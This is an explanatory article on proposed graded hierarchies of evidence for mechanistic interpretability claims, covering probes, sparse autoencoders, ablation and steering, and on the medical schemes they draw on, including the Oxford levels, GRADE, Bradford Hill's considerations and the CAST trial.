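# Graded hierarchies of evidence for interpretability claims, and the medical schemes behind them

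## What interpretability claims say and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, so researchers have to discover them afterwards. An interpretability claim is a statement about what some part of a network represents, computes or causes. Examples include the claims that a neuron responds to curves in an image, that a group of components picks the name that should come next in a sentence, and that a direction among a network's internal numbers makes a chatbot refuse requests.

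The evidence behind interpretability claims varies. One researcher may have looked at twenty examples, while another has correctly predicted what would break when part of the model was removed. A graded hierarchy of evidence ranks claims by the support they have. Medicine has long used such hierarchies for claims about treatments. Several proposals, most from 2026, would create one for interpretability, and some of them cite medicine as a model.

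### Activations, features and interventions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Activations are the numbers the model produces at an internal point. Each layer of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B outputs 4,096 of them per token. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can single out, such as a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which carries information from one token to another.

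Neurons are poor units of meaning because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains, a single neuron often responds to several kinds of input. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" (called latents in some papers) from a large learned dictionary. If $h$ is the list of activations for one token, the SAE computes a list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a constant. For example, the activations for "dogs" might be rewritten as a weighted sum of an "animal" feature and a "plural" feature.

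A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, a probe trained on the activations for thousands of words, each labeled "noun" or "not a noun", learns to guess the label of a new word. By itself, a successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the property.

The other tools change the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher can set one attention head to zero and measure how far the probability of "Rome" falls after "the capital of Italy is". Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from the Italian prompt into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from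 "Paris" to "Rome", the patched component carries information that differs between the two answers. The experiment cannot detect information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour, such as a "refusal" direction that makes a chatbot decline a harmless request.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. If the full network scores "are" four units higher than "is" after a plural subject, and the circuit alone scores it three units higher, the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour. That fraction can change with the kind of ablation.

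### Evidence that a feature represents nouns

One example of an interpretability claim is that a single SAE feature represents nouns. Mechanistic Validity, an unreviewed website that sorts interpretability claims into five tiers, uses this as a worked example on its page *Verdict Tier 1*. The example concerns a feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and its numbers are only illustrative. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) report real numbers in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, published in the proceedings of the language-processing conference EMNLP. They ran an SAE with 131,072 features over LLaMA-3-8B's activations on about 250,000 tokens of English, each labelled with its part of speech.

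The easiest evidence to collect is a list of the inputs on which the feature is most active. In the website's example, 18 of the top 20 are nouns. The list suggests a hypothesis but does little to test it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people can find a plausible explanation even for arbitrary directions, and that annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which text collection supplied the examples. The list also leaves out every noun on which the feature stays at zero and every verb on which it is weakly active. To check those cases, a researcher has to use the label to predict the feature's activity on new words, including words that can be either a noun or a verb, as in "the drink" and "to drink".

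Correlation over a labelled corpus is a stronger check, but the real data are less tidy than the example. The probe that Bondielli and colleagues trained on SAE features reached an accuracy of 0.88. When they gave every word form a random label, the probe still reached 0.54 by memorising words, so a good part of the score can be reached without grammatical information. They needed 498 features to cover 17 categories, with no single feature for nouns, and 12 percent of the features served more than one category. On simple sentences such as "I see the dog", the group of features for a category was nearly always active on words in that category (recall 0.94), but it was also very often active on other words (precision 0.19). A probe on the input embeddings, before any layer, also scored 0.88, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model works out nouns at this layer. Bondielli and colleagues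 also warn that a probe's weights are not direct causal evidence.

Causal evidence requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. A model should favour continuations like "was" after "the drink" and continuations like "water" after "to drink". If the feature represents that a word is a noun, setting it to zero on "the drink" should shift the predictions towards continuations like "water". The shift should be larger than the one caused by zeroing a random feature of similar size, and unrelated predictions should not get worse.

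Two things complicate the ablation. An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly, so a researcher who swaps in the edited reconstruction also throws away the error $e = h - (b + Dz)$, and the damage may come from that. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a preprint that surveys 138 studies, set out the edit that keeps the error in place:

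$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ is the list of coefficients after the change. The other complication is that a null result is hard to read. Where many features share a category, as in the part-of-speech data, the rest may make up for the missing one, and the model may really use a feature that it can also do without.

Steering is the opposite test. Researchers add the feature on "to drink" and check whether the model continues as if it had read a noun. The effect may not match the feature's label. In the preprint *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top examples. Without steering, the model produced disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. When a moderate amount of the feature was added, the model began to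 talk like a contemplative philosopher, though coherently in only a minority of samples. With a large amount, the disclaimers vanished, although the label suggests they should have become more common.

Large changes to a model's activations can also break the model regardless of their direction, so steering experiments need a control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the activations equally far in random directions. Suppressing three features together turned 7 of 72 completions into strings of placeholder text, while the random directions did so in 6 of 2,400, though they too made the model's vocabulary poorer. The difference in placeholder text is decent evidence that the particular directions mattered.

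Even a well-controlled experiment that changes the output may not reveal the mechanism the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, published by Makelov and others in 2024, in which the patched direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could drive the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model had not been using.

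The last kind of evidence is a prediction that the researcher states before the test. For the noun feature, the researcher might predict that on 200 invented words ("a blick", "to blick"), the feature will be active in at least 90 percent of noun uses and at most 10 percent of verb uses, and that zeroing it will change the continuation only in the noun uses. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure in which the researcher registers the prediction before anyone generates the test data, tests it blind on held-out models, and then runs interventions with controls. Stating a prediction first can be combined with any of the other tests, and it guards against fitting the label to the results. However, a confirmed prediction about when a feature is active doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

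### Why readers want grades

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a preprint on how models explain their own decisions, separates four findings that ordinary usage conflates. A variable can be present in the activations, an attribution method (which estimates how much each component contributed to an output) can point to it, disturbing it can change the output, and the model can actually use it. None of the first three establishes the fourth, but a researcher with any one of these findings could write in an abstract that "this feature represents nouns". Published papers seldom make the distinction clear in their wording. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) judged that roughly half of 186 claims, with verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", could be read as saying more than the evidence allowed.

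Specialists can read a paper's methods section and discount its claims accordingly, but a hospital or regulator deciding whether to rely on a monitoring tool mostly cannot. The position paper *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) centres on this problem. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Only a third paper showed that both were partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare, which an outsider could not have known from reading either of the earlier papers alone. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines and a public record of replications, negative results and criticism, but they worry that passing a checklist can give a study a false air of rigour.

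### Grading a method, a study or a claim

Schemes can grade methods, studies or claims. A method's grade reflects the most it can show. For example, a probe can show that information is present, and an ablation can show that a part makes a difference. A study's grade reflects its controls, its samples and how openly it states its assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) grades at this level, auditing ten interpretability papers and marking each separately. A claim's grade reflects how well all the evidence for and against it, from however many papers, supports it.

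The part-of-speech study shows how much the grades for a study, its method and its claims can differ. The study should get a high grade because it is careful and uses held-out data, with random labels and random features as controls. Its main method is probing, which most people would rank low for causal questions. The grade for a claim depends on the type of claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer a table of weak, moderate and stronger evidence with a separate row for each type, and they say that the criteria do not measure a paper's overall quality. They count predicting a property on held-out data, with a relevant baseline, as moderate evidence for a claim about prediction. For a claim about a feature's role in the mechanism, they rank coactivation alone as weak evidence and require a targeted intervention for moderate evidence. The study's experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that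 these features predict part of speech, but very little evidence that the model uses them to process nouns.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* likewise grades the claim and states that it does not judge the paper. Under its rules, a claim with measurements but no causal test stays in the lowest tier, "Proposed", however good the measurements are. A claim's grade can also fall when someone else publishes a contrary result, even though the quality of the original study hasn't changed. The two conflicting papers that Lan and colleagues describe might each have earned a good grade as a study, but only a grade for the claim could reflect the conflict between them.

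### What "modelled on medicine" can mean

Medicine's levels of evidence rank study designs, with randomised trials above observational studies. The simplest interpretability version would rank ablation above probing and probing above lists of top examples, but the parallel is loose. Medicine values randomisation because it guards against hidden differences between the patients who got a treatment and those who did not. Interpretability researchers avoid this problem because they can run the same input through the same network with and without the change. Ranking interventions highest does not settle the doubts that remain, which are whether the model would ever produce the edited activations and whether those activations act by the route it normally uses.

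A scheme can also borrow a rating procedure. GRADE, a medical system with four ratings from high to very low, gives a body of evidence a starting rating based on study design, then adjusts it for stated reasons, such as inconsistent results. Mechanistic Validity names GRADE as one of its origins, along with the nine considerations for judging causal claims that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. It also sets conditions for moving claims up or down its tiers, but its claims start at the bottom and rise as researchers add kinds of evidence. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026), a scheme for curators who judge single findings from basic and pre-clinical research, does not adopt GRADE's rules, noting that they were made for bodies of clinical evidence. An interpretability claim supported by only one paper similarly lacks a body of evidence to rate.

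Other proposals take little more from medicine than a precedent or some terms. Lan and colleagues cite GRADE to show that standard guidelines can work in an established field, but they don't adopt its steps. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) presents a ladder of claims for science in general, which it calls "similar in spirit" to medical grading, and leaves each field to set its own thresholds. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* lists "graded response" and "selectivity" among the criteria of what it calls a Pharmacology Casebook. In pharmacology, a graded response is an effect that grows with the dose. The labelled effect of the disclaimer feature in Qwen was strongest without steering and disappeared as steering strength increased. The pharmacological term does not settle whether that counts against the feature, the label or the choice of steering strength.

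## Levels of evidence in medicine

Doctors use levels of evidence, which are rankings of study designs, mainly to judge whether a treatment works. Reasoning from how the body works ranks lowest or is left out.

### The Canadian and Oxford rankings

*The periodic health examination* (1979) was a Canadian task force's report on which tests and treatments belonged in a routine medical check-up. It sorted the evidence into three levels. The philosopher Christopher Blunt, who traces the history of such rankings in *The Pyramid Schema*, considers this the first evidence hierarchy in the modern sense. Archie Cochrane's *Effectiveness and Efficiency* had, however, already ranked randomised trials above all other evidence in 1972.

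Level I was evidence from a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to treatment at random. Level II was observational evidence, in which doctors and patients choose the treatment. Level II-1 covered cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not get a treatment and compare their outcomes, and case-control studies, which start from people who already have a disease and compare their past with that of people who don't. Level II-2 covered comparisons between times or places with and without the treatment. Level III covered expert opinion, clinical experience and descriptive studies. A later version, the *Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care levels of evidence* (2001), gives controlled trials without randomisation their own level, just below randomised trials.

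David Sackett, who worked on the 1979 ranking, later helped found evidence-based medicine, a movement that from 1992 urged doctors to rely on clinical studies more than on the authority of senior colleagues. The movement's key early texts contained no hierarchy. Gordon Guyatt and colleagues introduced one in 1995 in the *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, a series of articles that taught doctors to read research. By the time the series became a book in 2001, the hierarchy was one of its two fundamental principles.

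The 1995 ranking covered only studies of groups of patients. It excluded laboratory research and physiology, which were separate kinds of knowledge that a doctor could use alongside those studies. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's table, which the centre's own accounts date to either 1998 or September 2000, included them. Its lowest level covered expert opinion and conclusions drawn from physiology, bench research or "first principles". Blunt (2015), in his doctoral thesis *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that this apparent concession to laboratory science was a demotion, because it made biology something to fall back on when better evidence was missing.

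Other organizations made their own versions, and Blunt counted 195 distinct hierarchies published from 1979 onwards. Most keep the order of the Canadian hierarchy, with trials first, then observational studies, then everything else.

### The 2011 table

In 2011 an international group led by Jeremy Howick simplified the Oxford table. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, list seven questions that a doctor might ask and up to five steps for each. The doctor starts at step 1 and moves on only if there is nothing there. Four of the questions show how the steps work:

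| Step | Does this treatment help? | Is this test accurate? | What happens without treatment? | How common is the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials, or an n-of-1 trial | Systematic review of cross-sectional studies with blinding and a consistent reference standard | Systematic review of inception cohort studies | Current local survey of a random sample, or a census |
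| 2 | Randomised trial, or observational study with a dramatic effect | One such cross-sectional study | Inception cohort study | Systematic review of surveys that can be matched to local conditions |
| 3 | Cohort study with a control group but no randomisation | Study of non-consecutive patients, or without a consistent reference standard | Other cohort study, or the control arm of a randomised trial | Local sample that is not random |
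| 4 | Case series, case-control study, or comparison with past patients | Case-control study, or a poor reference standard | Case series, case-control study, or poor cohort study | Case series |
| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning | Mechanism-based reasoning | None | None |

A systematic review uses a stated search method to collect all the studies on a question. An n-of-1 trial switches a single patient between treatments in random order, and a case series describes a set of patients without a comparison group. An inception cohort study follows patients from an early point in their disease. A reference standard is the best available way to determine who has the disease.

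The steps for the remaining questions, on common harms, rare harms and screening, resemble those for treatment. One difference is that a systematic review of case-control studies nested within a larger cohort can reach step 1 for common harms.

The best design therefore depends on the question. A randomised trial is excellent evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it is not listed in the column for questions such as how common high blood pressure is. Lamsiyah and colleagues follow the same principle in their proposed table of evidence by claim type for interpretability. Howick and colleagues also let users lower a study's level for poor quality, imprecise or inconsistent results, a poor match to the question or a very small effect, and raise it for a large effect. GRADE is a full procedure for making adjustments of this kind.

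### Why randomised trials rank high

Suppose that a drug has no effect, and that 100 patients have a mild form of a disease and 100 have a severe form. With or without the drug, 10 percent of the mild cases and 40 percent of the severe cases will die. Doctors prefer to give the drug to patients who seem strong enough to tolerate it, so 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe patients get it. Of the 100 treated patients, 16 die (8 mild and 8 severe), compared with 34 of the 100 untreated patients (2 mild and 32 severe), so the drug appears to cut deaths by more than half.

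Severity is a confounder in this example, because it affects both who gets the drug and who dies. Let $T$ be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the outcomes that the same patient would have with and without the drug. The difference between the two groups is then

$$E[Y_1 \mid T=1]-E[Y_0 \mid T=0] = E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid T=1] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid T=1]-E[Y_0 \mid T=0]\big)$$

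The term before the brackets is the drug's real effect on the people who took it, which is zero here. The term in brackets is the difference the groups would have shown without the drug, 0.16 − 0.34 = −0.18. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, each group has about 50 mild and 50 severe patients, about 25 patients die in each group, and the bracketed term is close to zero.

Researchers who know about severity can also correct for it without randomising, by comparing equally severe cases. They can't do this for factors they didn't measure or think of. Random assignment balances those too on average, although the groups in a small trial can still differ by chance. The Oxford Centre gives this as the main reason for the order of its table, which lists designs with less risk of confounding first.

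Randomisation can't prevent problems that arise after assignment. If patients who feel worse on the drug drop out, the groups that remain are no longer comparable. The older Oxford table therefore placed a trial that had lost more than a fifth of its patients at the same level as a cohort study.

Confounding could in principle make observational studies badly wrong. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has examined more than once how wrong they usually are. Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero (2014) compared the results of trials and observational studies in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs compared with those assessed in randomized trials*. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) updated the work under the same title without changing its conclusions. The update covers 47 reviews that had compared the two kinds of study on the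 same health question. These reviews together drew on 2,869 randomised trials and 3,924 observational studies.

For the 34 reviews in their main analysis, Toews and colleagues divided the effect found in trials by the effect found in observational studies. The average of this "ratio of ratios" was 1.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.15. If a drug multiplied the risk of death by 0.75 in observational studies, a ratio of 1.08 would mean that it multiplied the risk by 0.81 in trials, a slightly smaller benefit. For medicines alone, the ratio was 1.12.

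An average close to 1 can hide disagreement, because overestimates on some questions can cancel underestimates on others. Trials and observational studies agreed on average in only 23 of the 34 reviews, and Toews and colleagues could not explain much of the variation. They rated the certainty of their finding as low, partly because only 11 of the 47 reviews had a low overall risk of bias. The result is decent evidence against dismissing observational studies as a class, but a doctor with no trial to consult cannot use it to judge whether a trial would contradict a particular observational study.

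### Ranking methods or ranking evidence

Blunt objects that hierarchies rank methods, when what matters is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. He thinks they rest on two assumptions that don't hold, one of which is that it makes sense to appraise each study in isolation. A third trial adds little when two good trials already agree and a great deal when they conflict, but hierarchies give it the same level in both cases.

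The other assumption is that good evidence about an average effect can justify a strong recommendation. Suppose one painkiller gives great relief to half of patients and none to the rest, while another gives everyone moderate relief. The average effects could be identical, and large randomised trials of both drugs would count as the same level of evidence. A doctor would still want to know which drug helps only some patients, and what distinguishes the patients who respond.

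Earlier critics had mostly attacked the idea that any randomised trial beats any observational study. Blunt accepts that more careful hierarchies escape this criticism but argues that they fail in other ways. A hierarchy that makes only modest claims is too weak to help a doctor. GRADE allows for exceptions but still leaves out how much a treatment's effect varies between patients. A hierarchy offered as a rule of thumb needs evidence that its users make better decisions, and he finds little.

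The Oxford Centre defends its table as a rule of thumb. In the introduction to the *Levels of Evidence* (2011), it asks readers to imagine that they have five boxes of evidence and a few minutes, or at most a few hours, to decide on a treatment. A PubMed database search for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and the blood thinner warfarin returned 2,175 articles, but only seven when limited to randomised trials. A doctor without a systematic review to hand would sensibly read those seven first. The centre states that the levels do not provide a definitive judgement of quality or a recommendation, and that lower-level evidence will sometimes be stronger.

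The centre also considered exceptions to the ranking. For instance, a biased systematic review might favour a treatment that a large, careful trial had found useless. More columns could separate good reviews from bad ones, but nobody could use a table with ten or twenty columns quickly, and there would still be exceptions. The centre kept the table simple and asked people to use their judgement, though it admitted that hierarchies encourage them to stop doing so.

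The defence works well when a doctor uses the levels to search for evidence. A poor first guess about where to look wastes a few minutes, and the doctor can still read the study critically. But the centre notes that systematic reviewers and policy makers have also used the Oxford levels to judge how strong evidence is. When a level is presented as a verdict on a claim, the reader may never look at the study, and Blunt's criticism applies in full.

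Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, examines what it means to rank one study design above another. The two readings he finds most credible are that the higher design is typically stronger and that it is stronger under ideal conditions. These readings can give different rankings. If trials in some field are usually small and badly run, they could be stronger than another design under ideal conditions but not in the typical case.

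The familiar pyramid of evidence is also unclear. Its designer, Martin Mellish, told Blunt that he had made it in 20 minutes in Microsoft Paint, for an online course for overworked medical students. He meant the wide base to show that the questions answered in later trials come from laboratory work and expert opinion. Many readers have since taken the base to represent the worst evidence.

### The dispute over mechanisms

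Mechanism-based reasoning starts from what a treatment does inside the body and infers what it will do for the patient. The standard argument for ranking it last is based on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives and prescribed them widely.

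CAST tested the two drugs in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats as expected, but they also appear to have triggered fatal heart rhythms, which outweighed any benefit. Doctors understood one mechanism well, but could not tell from it what else the drugs would do. The trial measured the net result of all the drugs' effects.

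*Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) argues that evidence of mechanisms should complement evidence of correlation, not rank below it. Evidence of correlation comes from statistical studies, including randomised trials. Each kind can make up for a weakness in the other. A trial can show a net effect that nobody could have predicted from the mechanism, while knowing the mechanism helps to show whether a correlation is real and which groups of patients researchers should study separately.

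A trial that Leibovici reported in 2001 shows why a good design may not be enough to make a result convincing. He randomly divided the records of patients with bloodstream infections into two groups and had someone pray for one group, years after the patients had left hospital. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Judged by design alone, this is a randomised trial at step 2 of the Oxford table. Almost nobody believes the result, because there is no credible way for a prayer to shorten a fever that ended years earlier.

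CAST and the prayer trial are compatible, and neither implies that one kind of evidence should always outrank the other. CAST shows that a well-supported mechanism can't replace a measurement of the outcome. The prayer trial shows that people rightly discount a measured outcome when no mechanism could explain it. Neither trial settles how to weigh the two kinds of evidence together, but doctors had an informal way to do this before medicine had formal levels of evidence.

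Austin Bradford Hill, who had designed a celebrated early randomised trial, of the antibiotic streptomycin, wrote his nine considerations of 1965 for hazards such as smoking and factory dust, where a trial is usually impossible. Each concerns the association between an exposure and a disease:

- **Strength:** how large the association is.
- **Consistency:** whether different researchers find it in different places and circumstances.
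- **Specificity:** whether the exposure goes with a particular disease rather than with many.
- **Temporality:** whether the exposure comes before the disease.
- **Biological gradient:** whether more exposure brings more disease.
- **Plausibility:** whether a causal link makes biological sense.
- **Coherence:** whether it fits what is already known about the disease.
- **Experiment:** whether removing the exposure reduces the disease.
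- **Analogy:** whether similar exposures have similar effects.

Plausibility and coherence draw on knowledge of mechanisms, and the other considerations rely mostly on observation. Hill did not rank or score the nine, and he insisted that none of them was proof or indispensable. This makes the list flexible, but two people can apply it to the same evidence and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

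Later work tries to treat mechanisms more explicitly. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, a 2018 book by Parkkinen, Clarke, Illari, Russo, Williamson and others, sets out procedures for finding and rating evidence of mechanisms and for combining the result with a rating of the statistical evidence. This improves on the Oxford table, which puts a chain of well-tested steps and a plausible guess both at step 5. It also makes grading much more demanding, because the grader has to examine each part of a proposed mechanism and look for other mechanisms that might counteract it.

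### Medical levels applied to disease mechanisms

The Oxford table treats a mechanism as evidence for a claim about treatment, whereas in interpretability the mechanism is usually the claim itself. Mechanisms are also the claims in dismech, a database of disease mechanisms that supports each claim with quoted sentences from published papers. The Monarch Initiative, which builds open databases on genes and diseases, considered adding a level of evidence to each quotation. It first ran a test, described in *Pilot*, an unreviewed working document. A script sorted the cited papers into rough levels based on their classification in MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers.

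Of 17,425 items of evidence about how diseases arise, 82 (0.47 percent) cited a randomised trial. Adding systematic reviews and guidelines raised the share to 2.26 percent. Among items about treatments, the same three types made up 11.77 percent. The Monarch Initiative concluded that the other 97.7 percent of the mechanism items would receive the lowest level or none. That somewhat overstates the problem, since 12.49 percent were case reports or case series, which belong at step 4 of the Oxford table. Still, a scale that puts nearly everything in its bottom steps does little to separate strong claims about mechanisms from weak ones.

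The few items that did cite a trial revealed a more serious problem. One cited the 1994 trial of riluzole, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, to support the claim that too much of the chemical glutamate contributes to the disease. Riluzole acts against glutamate, and the trial tested whether it helped patients survive. A benefit would make the glutamate explanation more likely, but the drug might work in some other way, or the excess glutamate might be a consequence of the real cause. The trial was therefore strong evidence about the drug but much weaker evidence about the mechanism. The database's curator had marked the support as "partial", a judgement that could not have been made from the paper's study design alone.

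In another case, a single trial of a drug for coeliac disease supported four items. One quotation reported the trial's own finding that the drug had preserved normal gene activity in the gut. Another came from the background section and repeated what earlier papers had found about the disease. Grading by the paper's design would have given both quotations the same level.

Human graders don't always agree on levels, even in easier conditions. The pilot cites a 2005 study by Obremskey and colleagues, in which five reviewers assigned levels to 382 articles from orthopaedic journals. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.62 between experienced and inexperienced reviewers and 0.75 among experienced reviewers. The study excluded basic science, reviews and case reports, which make up much of what dismech relies on. The pilot suggests trying medical levels on the treatment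 sections, where they fit fairly well, and perhaps developing a separate scheme for claims about mechanisms.

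## GRADE and the rating of certainty

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a procedure for rating how certain doctors can be about a treatment's effect, based on all the relevant studies. A working group developed it in the 2000s. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports that an appraisal of 106 existing rating systems had by then found none that could distinguish high-quality from low-quality evidence. More than 110 professional organisations have endorsed GRADE, and Cochrane has required it in its reviews since 2013.

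GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Study design sets only the starting point for this rating, whereas it largely determines the level in the Oxford table. Over 20 years, the instructions for GRADE had spread across many papers, so Gordon Guyatt and his colleagues published a shorter version, Core GRADE, as a seven-part series in the medical journal BMJ in 2025. In their introduction, *Why Core GRADE is needed*, they admit that some of the earlier guidance was out of date and poorly organised.

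### Choosing what to rate

GRADE users first write a question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. They rate each outcome separately, because the same trials can provide good evidence about pain and very little about deaths. For each outcome, a meta-analysis combines the results of the studies in a systematic review. It produces a weighted average with a 95 percent confidence interval. Users work with absolute effects, because a drug that halves a risk might lower it from 40 percent to 20 percent or only from 2 percent to 1 percent.

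Next, users decide which claim to rate. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds: no effect, and the minimal important difference (MID), which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the estimated effect is larger than the MID, users rate their certainty that the true effect is important. If it is smaller, they rate their certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference, so evidence that a treatment doesn't work can also get a high rating.

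The choice of threshold can change the grade given to the same evidence. In trials of corticosteroids for patients with pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. Users who ask only whether the drugs save any lives would not rate down for imprecision, because the whole interval shows fewer deaths. Users who set the minimal important difference (MID) at 10 deaths per 1,000 would rate down, because the true number might be as low as 6, but users who set it at 5 would not.

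The study design then sets the starting certainty. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies start at low, mainly because of confounding. *GRADE Guidelines* 18 (2019) has a different rule for reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in non-randomised studies. These reviewers start at high and then usually rate down two levels for confounding, so the evidence still tends to end up at low. Core GRADE keeps the simpler rule of starting non-randomised studies at low.

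### Rating down and rating up

Users can lower the rating for problems in five domains. To illustrate each one, this section uses the question of whether fewer patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, die on a reduced dose of corticosteroids than on the standard dose.

Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies. For example, if a trial lost contact with many patients on the reduced dose, it might have missed some of their deaths. Users judge each study's risk of bias as low or high. They then decide whether to rate down the certainty based on how much weight the high-risk studies carry and whether those studies' results differ from the rest.

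Inconsistency means the studies' results differ without a good explanation, as when one trial finds fewer deaths on the reduced dose and another finds more. Indirectness means the studies do not match the question. The trials might have included only patients with severe kidney damage, while the doctor is treating people with mild disease. Publication bias arises when researchers or companies leave unfavourable results unpublished, which makes the published average look too good.

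Imprecision means the confidence interval is too wide to settle the claim. Users lower the certainty rating by one level if the interval crosses their threshold, and usually by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

Very large effects need another check even when the interval stays clear of the threshold, because later studies often fail to reproduce them. For outcomes such as death, Guyatt and colleagues suggest this check when the treatment appears to cut the risk by more than 40 percent, or possibly more than 30 percent. Users calculate how many patients a single trial would need to detect a modest effect, and they consider rating down if all the trials together had fewer. If $p_1$ is the risk without the treatment and $p_2$ is the risk with it, a standard formula for the number of patients per group is

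$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent chance of a false positive and a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect. For a modest effect that lowers the risk from 20 percent to 15 percent, the formula gives about 900 patients per group, or 1,800 in total. Ten trials with 60 patients each would fall far short of that, even if they appeared to show that the treatment halved deaths.

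A large effect is one of three kinds of finding that can raise a rating, mostly for non-randomised studies. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* gives the example of bicycle helmets, which reduced the odds of a head injury by about two-thirds in observational studies of cyclists who had crashed. Careful riders may be more likely to wear helmets, but it is hard to see how that could explain such a large difference among people who all crashed.

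A dose-response pattern, in which larger doses have larger effects, can also raise the rating. Confounding can raise it too, if it would make the effect look smaller than it is. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still do better than untreated ones, a comparison of equally sick patients would show a larger benefit.

### The vasculitis example from start to finish

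Guyatt and colleagues rate the evidence from a systematic review on vasculitis. The evidence starts at high certainty. The review estimated that the reduced dose prevented 21 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues set the minimal important difference (MID) at 10 deaths per 1,000. Since 21 is more than 10, they rate the certainty that the reduced dose prevents an important number of deaths.

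The interval crosses the MID, so the true benefit could be fewer than 10 deaths prevented, or none at all. This lowers the rating to moderate. The interval also includes more than 10 extra deaths, which would be an important harm, so the rating drops again to low. Assuming no problems in the other four domains, the final rating is low.

Each rating has a standard wording. A treatment "has" an important benefit at high certainty, "likely has" one at moderate certainty, and "may have" one at low certainty. At very low certainty, the wording is "we are very uncertain". Guyatt and colleagues also use the wording to decide how far to rate down. They think "may" describes the vasculitis result better than "likely", which supports rating down twice. This is useful in borderline cases but somewhat circular, because the rating is supposed to determine the wording.

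### Why certainty is separate from a recommendation

GRADE users rate certainty and make recommendations in two separate processes. They rate certainty for one outcome at a time, but weigh all the outcomes together when making a recommendation. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a guideline panel should make a strong recommendation when a treatment's desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear.

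Suppose a panel has low certainty that the reduced steroid dose saves lives but high certainty that it prevents serious infections. The panel could reasonably recommend the reduced dose, though probably only conditionally, since extra deaths remain possible. A high rating also doesn't guarantee a recommendation. A panel might be highly certain that a drug shortens a cold by half a day and still advise against the drug because it makes many people vomit. If one grade covered both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation, readers could not tell whether a weak recommendation came from poor evidence or from a close balance of benefits and harms.

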